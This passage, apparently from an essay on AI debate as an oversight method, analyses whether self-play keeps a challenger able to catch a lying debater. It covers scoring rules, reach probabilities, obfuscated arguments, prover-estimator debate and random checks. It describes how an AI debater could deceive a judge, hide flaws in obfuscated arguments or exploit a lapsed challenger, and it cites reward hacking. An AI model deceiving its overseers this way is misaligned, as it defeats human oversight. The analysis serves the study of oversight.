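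Even when Bob does argue, his lies differ from the ones he is supposed to deter. He lies because Alice has already given the right answer to whatever question came up. If Alice chose to lie, she could wait for a question on which she expected to get away with it, such as one where the flaw is hidden among subclaims that neither debater can check. So the practice covers the lies a losing debater resorts to, which are likely to be easier to refute than the lies a winning debater would choose.

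In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this format to train a single model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdicts supply the reward.) A weaker model judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. We would expect this from Shah's argument. But even at her best, Alice was wrong about a quarter of the time, so Bob had plenty of real errors to find, and the experiment can't show how he would have behaved if nearly all her answers had been right.

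Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous moves to remove any advantage from going first or second. Shah expected both debaters to be honest in this format, since the game is symmetric and honesty gives each of them at least an even chance. Demski had supposed that debaters would vary their answers, because one who gives the same answer as the opponent can't win, but accepted that a draw is better than losing with a worse answer.

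If Alice and Bob both say eight, there is no false answer to expose. Bob can't attack Alice's answer without attacking his own, although he might still dispute her supporting argument. Neither debater gets much practice at anything except answering the question.

The format has one advantage over answering in turn. If Alice deviates and says nine, Bob says eight as usual, and the disagreement is visible at once. He doesn't have to suspect her or decide whether checking is worth the effort. But he has to win at least half of the arguments that follow, so deterrence requires more skill from him than when he answers second, and training gives him less skill.

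Experimenters can prevent debaters from agreeing by telling each one which answer to defend. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, presented two-choice questions with assigned answers as a departure from the 2018 proposal. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters this way on reading questions, and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When a question has two possible answers and only one is right, experimenters can assign the sides without knowing which answer is right.

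When debaters are assigned sides, every debate contains a lie, which one debater practises exposing while the other practises making it convincing. Because neither debater chooses its answer, the reward never teaches the model to choose the truth. Getting an answer from the system therefore requires running the debate and taking the judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage of their own proposal that "no one is forced to lie", since it does not explicitly train agents for deception.

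They did assign sides in their one experiment, which tested whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the few pixels they took turns revealing. One debater named the right digit and the other a wrong one. The judge alone identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the six-pixel debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

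The liar had to name a digit in advance. Without this rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel debates and 59.7% of the four-pixel ones. Lying was a good deal harder when the liar had to commit to one digit.

These debaters were not trained, so they had no learned skill to lose. They chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, which let them work out a reply to a lie they had not seen before. The result supports the central claim, but it doesn't show whether a trained Bob would keep his skill.

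### What has to be true for self-play to be enough

Suppose Bob disputes every answer, and his challenges succeed at rate q against lies and rate f against true answers. Alice then earns 1 − 2f for the truth and 1 − 2q for a lie, so she earns 2(q − f) more by telling the truth. Self-play training therefore has to keep q above f, even when Alice lies so rarely that almost everything Bob disputes is true. If honest work reduces her payoff by c, the gap between q and f has to be more than c/2.

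Bob's practice at disputing true answers has to carry over to lies. He might learn to look for the weakest step in any argument, in which case he would find a real flaw whenever there was one. Or he might learn which complaints impress the judge and make them whether or not they are sound. His behaviour in training could look similar either way, because in both cases he objects to nearly everything.

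The judge also must not be too easily persuaded. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of Bob's criticism, it grew longer and he soon won almost every debate. If Bob beats true answers as often as lies, q equals f, and he deters lying no better than a passive challenger. Bob must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped only when it met this condition. Running both debaters on the same weights gives Bob Alice's knowledge, which will be enough only if Alice knows more than the judge.

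Finally, when lies come back, Bob has to recover faster than Alice improves at lying. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling when they matched debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, but a comparison over such short spans could miss a slow cycle. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained debaters in a prover–estimator game and found that they settled into degenerate strategies instead of the equilibrium the theory describes. A more direct test would take a Bob from late in a run in which Alice had become almost entirely honest, give him skilful lies, and measure how much of q remained.

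## The view that honest play leaves the challenger untrained

People who doubt that self-play will keep Bob practiced at challenging Alice mostly accept that honesty is an equilibrium of a well-designed debate. But they think the training rewards may not lead the debaters to that equilibrium, and that once Alice is honest, the rewards may no longer train Bob to give the replies that keep her honest. Some of them had helped design debate.

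### What the judge has to assume

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge then only has to look for evidence of a lie, which is much easier than weighing two whole arguments. The assumption will sometimes be false, but they argue that this is harmless in equilibrium. If a fully honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time, optimal play is honest, whatever the judge does when both debaters lie. They had not worked out how the assumption affects training, when both debaters may lie a lot.

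They worried in particular that the judge might reward complete honesty without rewarding a debater for becoming less dishonest. Suppose an argument contains 20 claims, and the judge reliably favours it only if all 20 are true. A debater who gets each claim right half the time produces such an argument about once in a million attempts. If the debater improves to 60%, it does so about 37 times in a million, so its reward hardly changes even though it has become noticeably more honest. A commenter on their write-up replied that when both debaters lie, the judge will tend to catch the more blatant liar first, which gives debaters some reward for lying less. That depends on how strictly judges treat mistakes that don't affect the answer.

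Barnes and colleagues were also unsure how a judge should read an unchallenged claim, since tactics affect which objections debaters raise. When Demski asked about this in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Christiano suggested a rule. If a debate could run for N + 1 rounds and nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N rounds. He said that this assumption fails early in training. Even at the end, he said, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. If Bob has forgotten how to refute lies, he doesn't expect to gain anything from a challenge, so he stays silent whether a claim is true or false.

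Suppose Alice lies in 1% of debates and Bob never disputes a true answer. If he catches 90% of her lies, his silence lowers the chance that her answer is false from 1% to about 0.1%. If he catches none, his silence leaves it at 1%. If Alice then starts lying in 30% of debates, the chance rises to 30%, but the judge still sees Bob stay silent in every debate.

Demski also worried about judges who rule for whichever side seems more likely to be right. Once Alice almost always tells the truth, such a judge believes her and treats Bob's attacks as probable lies. If she gives 99 true answers for every lie, Bob needs evidence that is 99 times more likely when she is lying than when she isn't just to bring the judge to even odds. So Bob may lose even with a sound objection. Demski concluded that past some point the training signal gets worse as the debaters become more truthful. Recursion helps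 because a direct check of the last small claim should outweigh any presumption in Alice's favour. The worry is more serious for debates that end before they reach a claim the judge can check.

### A scoring rule that lets the loser concede

In the game from Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, one debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns. The debate ends when neither has more to say, or it may stop at random after any turn. After each turn, the judge assesses only the new statement, as if nobody were going to refute it. If the new statement seems to defeat the previous one, the speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing statement earns nothing. Points add up over the whole debate.

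In his example, someone has found $100 and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work instead. Alice answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat the donuts. Bob concedes.

| Turn | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
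| Alice proposes the kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's objection convinces the judge | −2 | +1 |
| Alice's answer convinces the judge | +1 | −2 |
| Bob concedes | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **−1** |

If Bob had conceded at the start, he and Alice would both have scored 0. Because he objected, they each lost a point, although her proposal survived.

The penalty has to be larger than the gain because the debate may stop before anyone answers a lie. Suppose it stops after each turn with 10% probability, and Alice refutes every false objection if she gets the chance. With a penalty of 1 point, a false objection earns Bob 1 point immediately and loses him 1 point nine times out of ten, for an average of +0.1, so he does better by lying than by conceding. With a penalty of 2 points, the average is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so he concedes. In general, a lie that convinces the judge gains points on average under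 Demski's rule only if the chance that someone refutes it is below one half.

Demski saw another advantage in his rule, which is that both debaters can be honest throughout. In zero-sum debate, Bob has to argue for something false whenever Alice has given the best answer, so developers can't penalise lying without disrupting the game. Under Demski's rule, if developers had a tool that detected deceptive reasoning inside a network, they could penalise it in both debaters. He noted that this advantage disappears if Bob must give his own answer before he may concede.

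But the rule gives Bob very little to do. Demski observed that in the honest equilibrium "players concede as soon as they are allowed to", and that "early resignations mean less training data". Honest debaters never reach the later part of the game, where debaters defeat dishonest objections, but developers want the system to be good at that part too. He didn't expect this to slow training much, since Bob has a reason to speak up whenever Alice's answer is poor. Bob has that reason only as long as he can still recognise a poor answer and show the judge what is wrong with it.

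Shah's main objection was that the rule can also silence an honest Bob. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob gains 1 point by refuting it, but then loses 2 if Alice finds a false reply that convinces the judge. If she finds one with probability d, he averages 1 − 2d, ignoring later turns, so he does better to concede when d is above one half. In the simplest zero-sum game, a passive challenger does no worse than a vigilant one while Alice is honest, but here, when d is that high, he does better even when she lies. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", and that d would have to be below 50% in every case, which he called a high bar.

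Shah also argued that no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, because nothing in the structure of such a game would let the players tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this for sufficiently skilled players. He realised that he had been making a weaker assumption, that convincing lies are harder to find than truths while the debaters are still learning. If that is right, lying already tends to lose in training, and the 2-point penalty adds little. He came to think that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for his rule to be useful, and added a note to the essay conceding that he had not given much of an argument for the rule.

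His concession does not remove the problem of short debates, but the same discussion shows when it arises. Demski had wondered whether honesty under the zero-sum rule might be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few debaters playing differently among an honest majority would always do worse. He then thought of a strategy that would not always do worse: "lie when you would otherwise have to concede, but otherwise be honest". This is the habit of false objections, which spreads if opponents sometimes fail to refute them. Even if opponents always refute them, a debater with the habit loses only debates it would have lost anyway, so training doesn't remove the habit.

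The invaders also give their opponents practice, and a 2-point penalty would end it by keeping the invaders out. Training data is therefore scarcest in the debates that seem to be going best, where Alice is honest and Bob gains nothing from false objections, either because the rules punish them or because Alice refutes them so reliably that he stops raising them.

### How seldom training reaches a lie

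Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. The system plays many games, and training raises the probability of moves that did better than expected. How much this changes Bob's play after a lie depends on the reach probability of that position.

Let d be the chance that a debate reaches a certain position in which Alice has lied, and let q be the chance that Bob challenges there. He gets +1 if he challenges and −1 if he accepts, so the position contributes d(2q − 1) to his average payoff over all debates. Raising q by one percentage point raises that average by 0.02 × d, which is 0.02 if every debate reaches the position and 0.000002 if one in ten thousand does. If no debate reaches it, the payoff Bob is trained to increase doesn't depend on what he would do there.

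Networks usually compute a score z and turn it into a probability with q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of Bob's average payoff with respect to z is 2d × q(1 − q). When q is 50%, the factor q(1 − q) is 0.25. When q is 1%, it is about 0.01, so a Bob who has almost stopped challenging learns about 25 times more slowly from the same lies, because he rarely tries a challenge and finds that it wins. Learning can stop entirely under GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same question. Brown, Kirch and colleagues point out that a critic who always defers gets the same reward on every attempt, so GRPO has no difference to learn from.

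A recursive debate also has many places to hide a lie. If each claim splits into five subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 places at the bottom. If 1% of a million debates contain a lie, there are 10,000 lies. Suppose the flaws are equally likely to be in any of these places, and Bob follows every one of them to the bottom. He would then reach each place 0.64 times on average.

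| Level | Places where the flaw can be | Average visits to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 400 |
| 3 | 125 | 80 |
| 4 | 625 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.64 |

With an average of 0.64 visits per place, chance alone would leave about 53% of the places at the bottom unvisited. Giving each place 100 visits would take more than 150 million debates at the same rate of lying.

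These figures are generous, because Bob reaches the lower levels only if he picks the false subclaim at every level above. If he picks it half the time at each level, he follows one lie in 64 to the bottom. That is about 156 lies in a million debates, or one visit for every hundred places.

Bob therefore gets the least training in the positions at the bottom of the recursion, where the judge decides the debate. A challenge at the first level helps him only if he can win the argument that follows, down to the last level. Backward induction, which showed that his threat was credible in the primes debate, starts from those bottom positions.

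In the discussion of how to judge debates, Shah suggested that when two debaters give the same answer, developers could discard it and sample again until the answers differ. If the debaters almost always agree, he said, training is probably finished. Demski objected that both debaters run on the same network and may agree on a wrong answer early in training. Resampling would then either leave those questions out of training or take a very long time to find a better answer.

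*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats the problem as unsolved. It lists "exploration guarantees", or assurance that training has tried enough of the possible behaviour, among the things debate needs before we can rely on it to reward the right behaviour. Guan and Hou, whose trained debaters settled into degenerate strategies, concluded that equilibrium incentives "do not reliably translate into learnable equilibria". Their result is weaker evidence for the worry about Bob than that conclusion suggests, because they used models with about a billion parameters, which may have been too small to learn the game even with plenty of practice.

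### The cycle this predicts

Irving and colleagues described debaters who become honest, forget how to refute lies, and then start lying again. Reach probabilities explain how each stage could lead to the next. In the worked game, which includes a penalty for effort, Alice gains by lying when Bob challenges less than 5% of the time, and Bob gains by checking when Alice lies more than 1% of the time.

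If Bob challenges often at first, lying loses, and Alice soon lies in far fewer than 1% of debates. Bob then loses more reward by challenging than he gains, so training pushes him to challenge less. He may also lose the ability to refute lies, because the updates from honest debates change the network he would use to do it, and no reward corrects the damage in positions he never reaches. Nothing looks wrong during this stage, because Alice's answers are still true and the verdicts are the same as before.

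Once Bob challenges less than 5% of the time, Alice does better by lying, although she still has to discover this. As her lies become more common, Bob again does better by checking, but he is relearning from a low q, where learning is slowest. The judge may also help less, because Bob may answer a lie with another lie, and Barnes and colleagues left open how dishonesty on both sides affects training. Eventually Bob catches enough lies that Alice does better by being honest, and the cycle starts again.

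The swings can be large in a simple learning model where the odds that Alice lies rise or fall at a rate proportional to what she gains or loses by lying, and Bob's odds of challenging change in the same way. Play moves around a closed loop, as the crime and inspection rates do in Ishikawa and Fontanari's large populations. If Alice starts by lying in 1% of debates and Bob by challenging in 20%, her rate of lying falls to about three in ten million before climbing to a peak of about 12%, and his rate of challenging falls as low as 0.3%.

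Averaged over a whole loop, Alice lies 1% of the time and Bob challenges 5% of the time, as in equilibrium. A developer who looked only at these averages would see nothing unusual, but the finished system's honesty would depend on when training stopped. The swings are larger if Bob starts out more vigilant. If he starts by challenging 95% of answers, Alice's lying peaks at about 93%, because she stays honest for so long that he almost completely stops challenging.

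The model simplifies heavily, reducing each player to a single number. Its lowest probabilities are also so small that a real run would never sample the move. The cycle could then stall with an honest Alice and a passive Bob until something outside the game, such as a change in the questions, led Alice to try lying.

### Practice that carries over

The calculation of 0.64 visits treats each of the 15,625 places as a separate skill. But a neural network uses the same weights at every position, so when Bob learns to find a false count of primes in one range, he should get better at finding one in another. The number of places therefore matters much less than how widely his skill carries over. If all the places called for a single skill, he would have 10,000 lies to practise it on. If the skill carried over only within groups of 100 similar places, he would have 64 per group.

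Brown and colleagues trained debaters that had first learned to give wrong answers on every subject. When training corrected them on some subjects, the improvement carried over almost fully to the others. But when the debaters were instructed to do badly on one subject, the improvement mostly stopped carrying over, and their performance on that subject, which came up rarely in training, improved slowly. The experiment mainly tested answering questions correctly, which may not behave like the skill of catching a lie.

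Bob also has some skill before debate training begins, because a language model has already been trained on many arguments and criticisms. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, adding a critic to a debate about programming questions made the chosen solutions more accurate, while optimising the critic as well produced only small, statistically insignificant gains. That fits the idea that much of a critic's value comes from general ability. But the test used only ten questions, and finding a mistake in a program may be easier than finding a flaw that a skilled liar has hidden.

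Sharing weights can also make Bob less likely to challenge false answers. In a million debates with 1% lies, 990,000 answers are true, and Bob should accept them whenever objecting carries a penalty. If he can't easily tell true answers from false ones, he learns from those debates to accept both. They outnumber the debates that train him to challenge by 99 to 1, and the habit of accepting carries over from one position to another as readily as the skill of finding flaws.

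## The view that the rules should make challenges routine

A protocol could give Bob something to do in every debate, so that Alice's honesty doesn't depend on a skill he rarely uses. He might estimate how likely each of her subclaims is to be true, or check one at random, whether or not he suspects a lie. Such protocols were mostly designed to solve a different problem, which is that Bob sometimes can't find a lie however much he practises.

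### Flaws that practice cannot find

Practice doesn't help Bob against an obfuscated argument, such as the one that splits up the possible factors of a large number. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the more familiar example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code probably has many bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where they are. Barnes encountered such arguments in debates between people, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters may tend to drift toward them.

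Alice can build an argument like this for almost any false claim F. She picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as not, and supports F with two subclaims: that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of them is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. Bob can't tell which without finding out whether A is true, and Alice chose A because neither of them knows. With additional uncertain statements and slightly more complicated wording, she can split each subclaim in two so that exactly one of the four is false, and after ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 subclaims, of which exactly one is false.

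Practice doesn't help Bob catch this kind of lie, because even after a million examples he wouldn't know whether A is true. Practice should help with the false count of primes from 6 to 10, since Bob can work out that only 7 is prime and may overlook this only because Alice hasn't lied for a long time. The two failures look alike in a single debate, where Bob disputes the wrong subclaim, or nothing at all, and Alice wins. Training him on more lies of the same kind would distinguish them, because his success rate should rise if he lacked practice and stay at one in 1,024 if he lacked information.

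Bob could also fail because Alice knows where the flaw is and he doesn't. Running both debaters on the same weights and letting Bob read Alice's thoughts should prevent this. But Irving, replying to a reader of his post with Brown-Cohen, said that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a much stronger model.

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by giving up recursion. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that the judge could check, so Bob can point to a bad one. A programmer in Alice's role, for example, would have to explain every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With all the information in front of him, Bob can always find the flaw, but he still needs that skill only when Alice lies, so the protocol doesn't fix his lack of practice.

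### Estimating in every debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion, but Bob no longer chooses where it goes. Instead he estimates probabilities, and Alice tries to find the ones he has got wrong. The rules include a number ρ that limits how delicate her argument can be. An argument is ρ-stable if being wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε makes one wrong about the conclusion with probability at most ρε. (The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error that came from an earlier definition of stability. The corrected version of July 2026 uses this one.) A debate goes as follows:

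1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
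4. Another draw picks one of these combinations, and a rule agreed beforehand turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she gains the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the reverse, and if she said "about right", she gains nothing. Bob gets the opposite of whatever she gets.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2 with that subclaim and the probability Bob gave it.
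6. After the last split, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and the ruling takes the place of the draw. Alice has to supply the facts for this ruling without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't fit them to the path it took.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the reward in step 1 is 1/256, the three draws are worth up to 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's ruling is worth up to 1. Every debate continues to the bottom level, and Bob makes estimates at every level even if Alice has never lied.

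In the earlier example of the false claim that x is prime, Bob uses his test to give the claim a probability of 0. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the square root of x, into ten ranges. Exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, so Bob gives each a 10% chance of being the only false one. Every draw then has one false subclaim, so the verdict is always that x is not prime. This matches his first estimate, so Alice can't gain from a contradiction. Each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If she picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

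This works only if Bob can give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If he had given each subclaim an independent 90%, all ten would come out true in about 35% of draws, and Alice could gain by saying that his first estimate of 0 was too low. If she secretly knew the factor, she could also gain by picking the range that contains it and saying "too high".

An honest Alice also needs protection from a lying Bob. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and Bob's first probability is too low by ε. This lowers Alice's average payoff in step 1 by ε/256. She says "too low", and if Bob tells the truth about the subclaims, he loses ε/64 in the first draw. To avoid that, he has to understate the subclaims too, and because the argument is 4-stable, he has to be off by at least ε/4 on one of them. Alice picks that one. The stakes are now four times higher, so he still loses at least ε/64. He can delay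 this loss until the judge rules, but he can't reduce it, and it is four times what he gained. An honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer all of her own subclaims, therefore gets an average payoff of at least 1/256 against any Bob.

An honest debater can lose if her only arguments for a true answer are unstable. Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, said that the protocol does not solve the examples she had first used to describe the problem. She had never doubted that ignoring everything that might be obfuscated could stop dishonest arguments. The hard part was accepting long honest arguments in which every step has to hold, such as the proof that a test for primes is correct. Debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a step in such a proof is right, but nobody can quickly tell which range of numbers contains a factor of a large number. She hoped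 for a protocol that could tell these cases apart, and Irving agreed with her assessment.

### When Alice changes

The proof that lying gives no advantage constructs a Bob for one particular Alice. The procedure starts with a Bob who gives every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. It then searches for a simple test, based on Alice's behaviour, that can tell his estimates from the truth. For example, a test might check whether his probability for the subclaim she would pick is usually too high. If a test works, the procedure adjusts his estimates so that it no longer does, then searches for another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that no such test remains after a limited number of adjustments. On average, this Alice can't benefit from his errors because she has no way of finding them.

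Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. It only shows that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need vastly more computation than Alice. The result about computation depends on splitting claims into few subclaims, since the bound on Bob's size grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Bob's estimates can work against one Alice and fail badly against another. Suppose Bob answers every question as Alice would, with complete confidence. Against an honest Alice his estimates are perfect. She earns 1/256, and no Bob can hold her to less, so copying is a best response. If she lies, he copies the lie, so the draw in step 1 matches her answer and she still earns 1/256 by saying "about right" in every round. But she could earn up to about 1 by steering the debate to a subclaim she knows is false and saying that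 Bob's probability is too high.

This Bob has the same fault as the passive challenger, so the Stackelberg condition excludes him too. But excluding him by definition doesn't produce a Bob who responds well when Alice lies, so training has to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a Bob who has caught up with her latest strategy. However, Guan and Hou used such a schedule in the runs that ended in degenerate strategies.

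While Alice is honest, the extra updates only reinforce Bob's copying. The schedule may still produce a Bob who relearns quickly when Alice begins to lie, which could be enough while training continues. But Bob stops learning when training ends, so if new kinds of questions then lead Alice to lie, he copies the lies.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, because it falls below a known threshold if she often lies. This is true against a good Bob, but against the copying Bob a lying Alice earns 1/256, the same as an honest one, so developers can't detect the lying from her payoff.

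Bob won't necessarily copy Alice's answers. Many of an honest Alice's subclaims may be questions whose right answer is no, and if Bob has to estimate for himself, he will get some of them wrong. Alice then picks his worst estimate, and he loses points for it. Bob gets this practice in every debate, which is the strongest reason to prefer these rules to ones that let him simply accept Alice's claims. Developers could encourage him to make his own estimates by hiding Alice's answers. But Irving wants Bob to be able to read Alice's thoughts so that she can't hide a flaw, and that would also let him copy her answers. Even without copying, Bob would practice on an honest Alice's subclaims, which may look quite different from those a dishonest Alice would use to hide a flaw.

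The theorem's guarantee also requires training to get very close to equilibrium. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions if each player's payoff is within 1/25,600 of the best available, and if her arguments are stable and answerable on all but one question in 25,600. A single ruling by the judge can change the payoff by as much as 1. Each further split makes both requirements four times stricter.

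### Checking at random instead of looking for the lie

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. Alice lists 99 papers and marks each one as supporting the claim or not, and the debate continues on one of her marks.

In general, Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each one, and both debaters know the rule that combines the answers into a conclusion. If her answers don't give the conclusion she is defending under that rule, she loses at once. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes, and she also loses at once if it is more sensitive than a preset limit ρ. Otherwise, he draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation. They continue with Alice's answer to that subclaim, and at the bottom the judge compares her final answer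 with the truth.

The calculation starts from what Li and colleagues call sensitive blocks, each a set of answers that would flip the conclusion if they all changed together. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while keeping the total weight of every sensitive block at 1 or more. This is a linear program, which standard methods can solve.

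The smallest possible sum is the fractional block sensitivity of the conclusion. This is usually defined by putting weights on the blocks and making their sum as large as possible, subject to the limit that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The two programs are duals, so they give the same number. When Alice's answers are correct, this number is also the smallest ρ for which her argument is stable in the sense of prover-estimator debate. Bob divides each subclaim's weight by the smallest sum to get his sampling probabilities.

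If Alice marks 66 of the 99 papers as supporting the claim, at least 17 of those marks must be wrong for there to be no majority. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the others zero, so the weights sum to ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. He then picks one of the 66 papers at random, with equal probability. If a majority of the papers do not support the claim, he finds a wrong mark with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. When Alice marks exactly two-thirds of a large number of papers as supporting the claim, ρ is about 4 and the minimum probability is about one in four.

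Other answers and other rules give very different numbers:

| Alice's answers to 99 subclaims | Rule for the conclusion | Fewest lies needed | ρ | Chance of picking a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 true, 33 false | True if most are true | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 true, 49 false | True if most are true | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 99 true | True if all are true (AND) | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |
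| 98 true, 1 false | True if all are true (AND) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With a limit of 4, Alice loses immediately in the second and third rows, even if every answer she gave is correct. Li and colleagues defend this for questions that rest on human judgment, where nobody should trust a conclusion that a single misjudged paper would overturn. In the last row, Alice says that the conclusion is false because one subclaim is false. Bob only has to check that subclaim, so verifying a counterexample takes little work however many subclaims there are.

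The proof that Bob catches lies follows one wrong answer down the tree. Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer at some level, and her subclaims have passed both checks. Correct answers to the subclaims would combine into the right conclusion, but hers combine into the wrong one, so some of hers are wrong, and correcting all the wrong ones would flip the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their total weight is at least 1. The sum of all the weights is at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which ones are wrong.

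If he does, Alice is defending a wrong answer at the next level, and the same argument applies there. With probability at least ρ^(−d), she is still defending a wrong answer after d levels, and the judge rules against her. She can escape only if one of Bob's draws is a true answer. If she fails a check before then, she loses sooner.

### What the checks cost

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/64 in one run. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim correctly never loses, so if she loses even once, she was lying. The probability that a lie survives n runs is at most (63/64)^n, which drops below 5% at 191 runs. The judge rules on one small claim per run, or 191 in total. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 small claims at the bottom.

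When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and random checks become inefficient. With ten subclaims to a claim and three levels, Bob catches a lie in at least one run in 1,000, so 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs. The full argument has only 1,000 small claims, so the judge would do better to read them all. A lower ρ means that the conclusion can be wrong only if the argument has many flaws, which makes Bob more likely to hit one by chance, though it doesn't make a hidden flaw easier to see.

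Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Suppose every level of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the small claims at the bottom are all different. Then a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d rulings to be wrong with probability at most ε, even if the checker sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob's help. In the example with 64, that means at least 58 rulings for 95% reliability.

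The checker has to divide a limited number of questions among all the small claims. However it does this, some set of small claims large enough to overturn the conclusion gets only a small share of the questions. If the lies are in that set, the checker will probably miss them.

This bound measures how much the judge's work increases when a protocol doesn't rely on Bob to find the flaw. When Bob can always point to the error, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the argument's size. Random checking multiplies that work by ρ at each level.

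### If Bob learns to sample

Li and colleagues describe following the rules as a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is best whatever the other does. They expect this to make training more stable than with prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. For Bob, the claim of dominance is slightly too strong in a single run. If he knew that Alice always put her lies in the first 17 papers, he would do better to check one of those every time. Li and colleagues prove that his chance of catching a lie is at least ρ^(−d) against every Alice, and that enough repetitions bring it close to 1.

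That still removes one difficulty, since Bob doesn't need to recognise a lie. But if Bob is a trained network, he has to keep sampling in the right proportions, and an honest Alice gives him no reason to, because he loses whichever paper he picks. His choices can then drift without affecting the reward. If he stops checking 17 of the 66 papers, Alice can put all 17 of her lies there and never lose. If he checks those 17 in only 1% of runs at every level, he catches her about once in a million runs instead of once in 64.

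Bob could forget to apply the sensitivity check in the same way. An honest Alice with a stable argument always passes it, so he gets no practice at rejecting arguments that fail. Without the check, Alice could mark 50 papers as supporting a false claim and win with a single false mark.

The simplest remedy is to have an ordinary program do this job instead of training Bob for it. The program can calculate the weights and make the draw because the weights depend only on the combining rule and Alice's answers, which are all visible. Its behavior doesn't drift, so the threat of a challenge stays the same however long Alice has been honest. Developers who want Bob to do something a program can't, such as using his knowledge of the subject to find flaws faster, still have to keep him in practice, perhaps by planting errors for him to find.

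Deterring Alice takes far fewer runs than catching her reliably. In the earlier game, she won or lost 1 point and saved 0.1 by skipping honest work. Suppose she loses the game if she loses any of n runs. With one run, lying lowers her expected score by 2/64, or about 0.03 points, which is less than the 0.1 she saves. Four runs lower it by about 0.12, so she does better to be honest.

Honest mistakes make repetition less useful than this suggests. Suppose Alice tries to be honest, but she or the judge gets 1% of the small claims at the bottom wrong. She loses about 1% of her runs, while a lying Alice loses at least 1.6%. Over 191 runs, the honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least once, so a rule that treats any loss as proof of lying would usually label her a liar. Telling 1% from 1.6% would take thousands of runs. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an honest Alice can answer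 every subclaim correctly.

### Spot checks without a second debater

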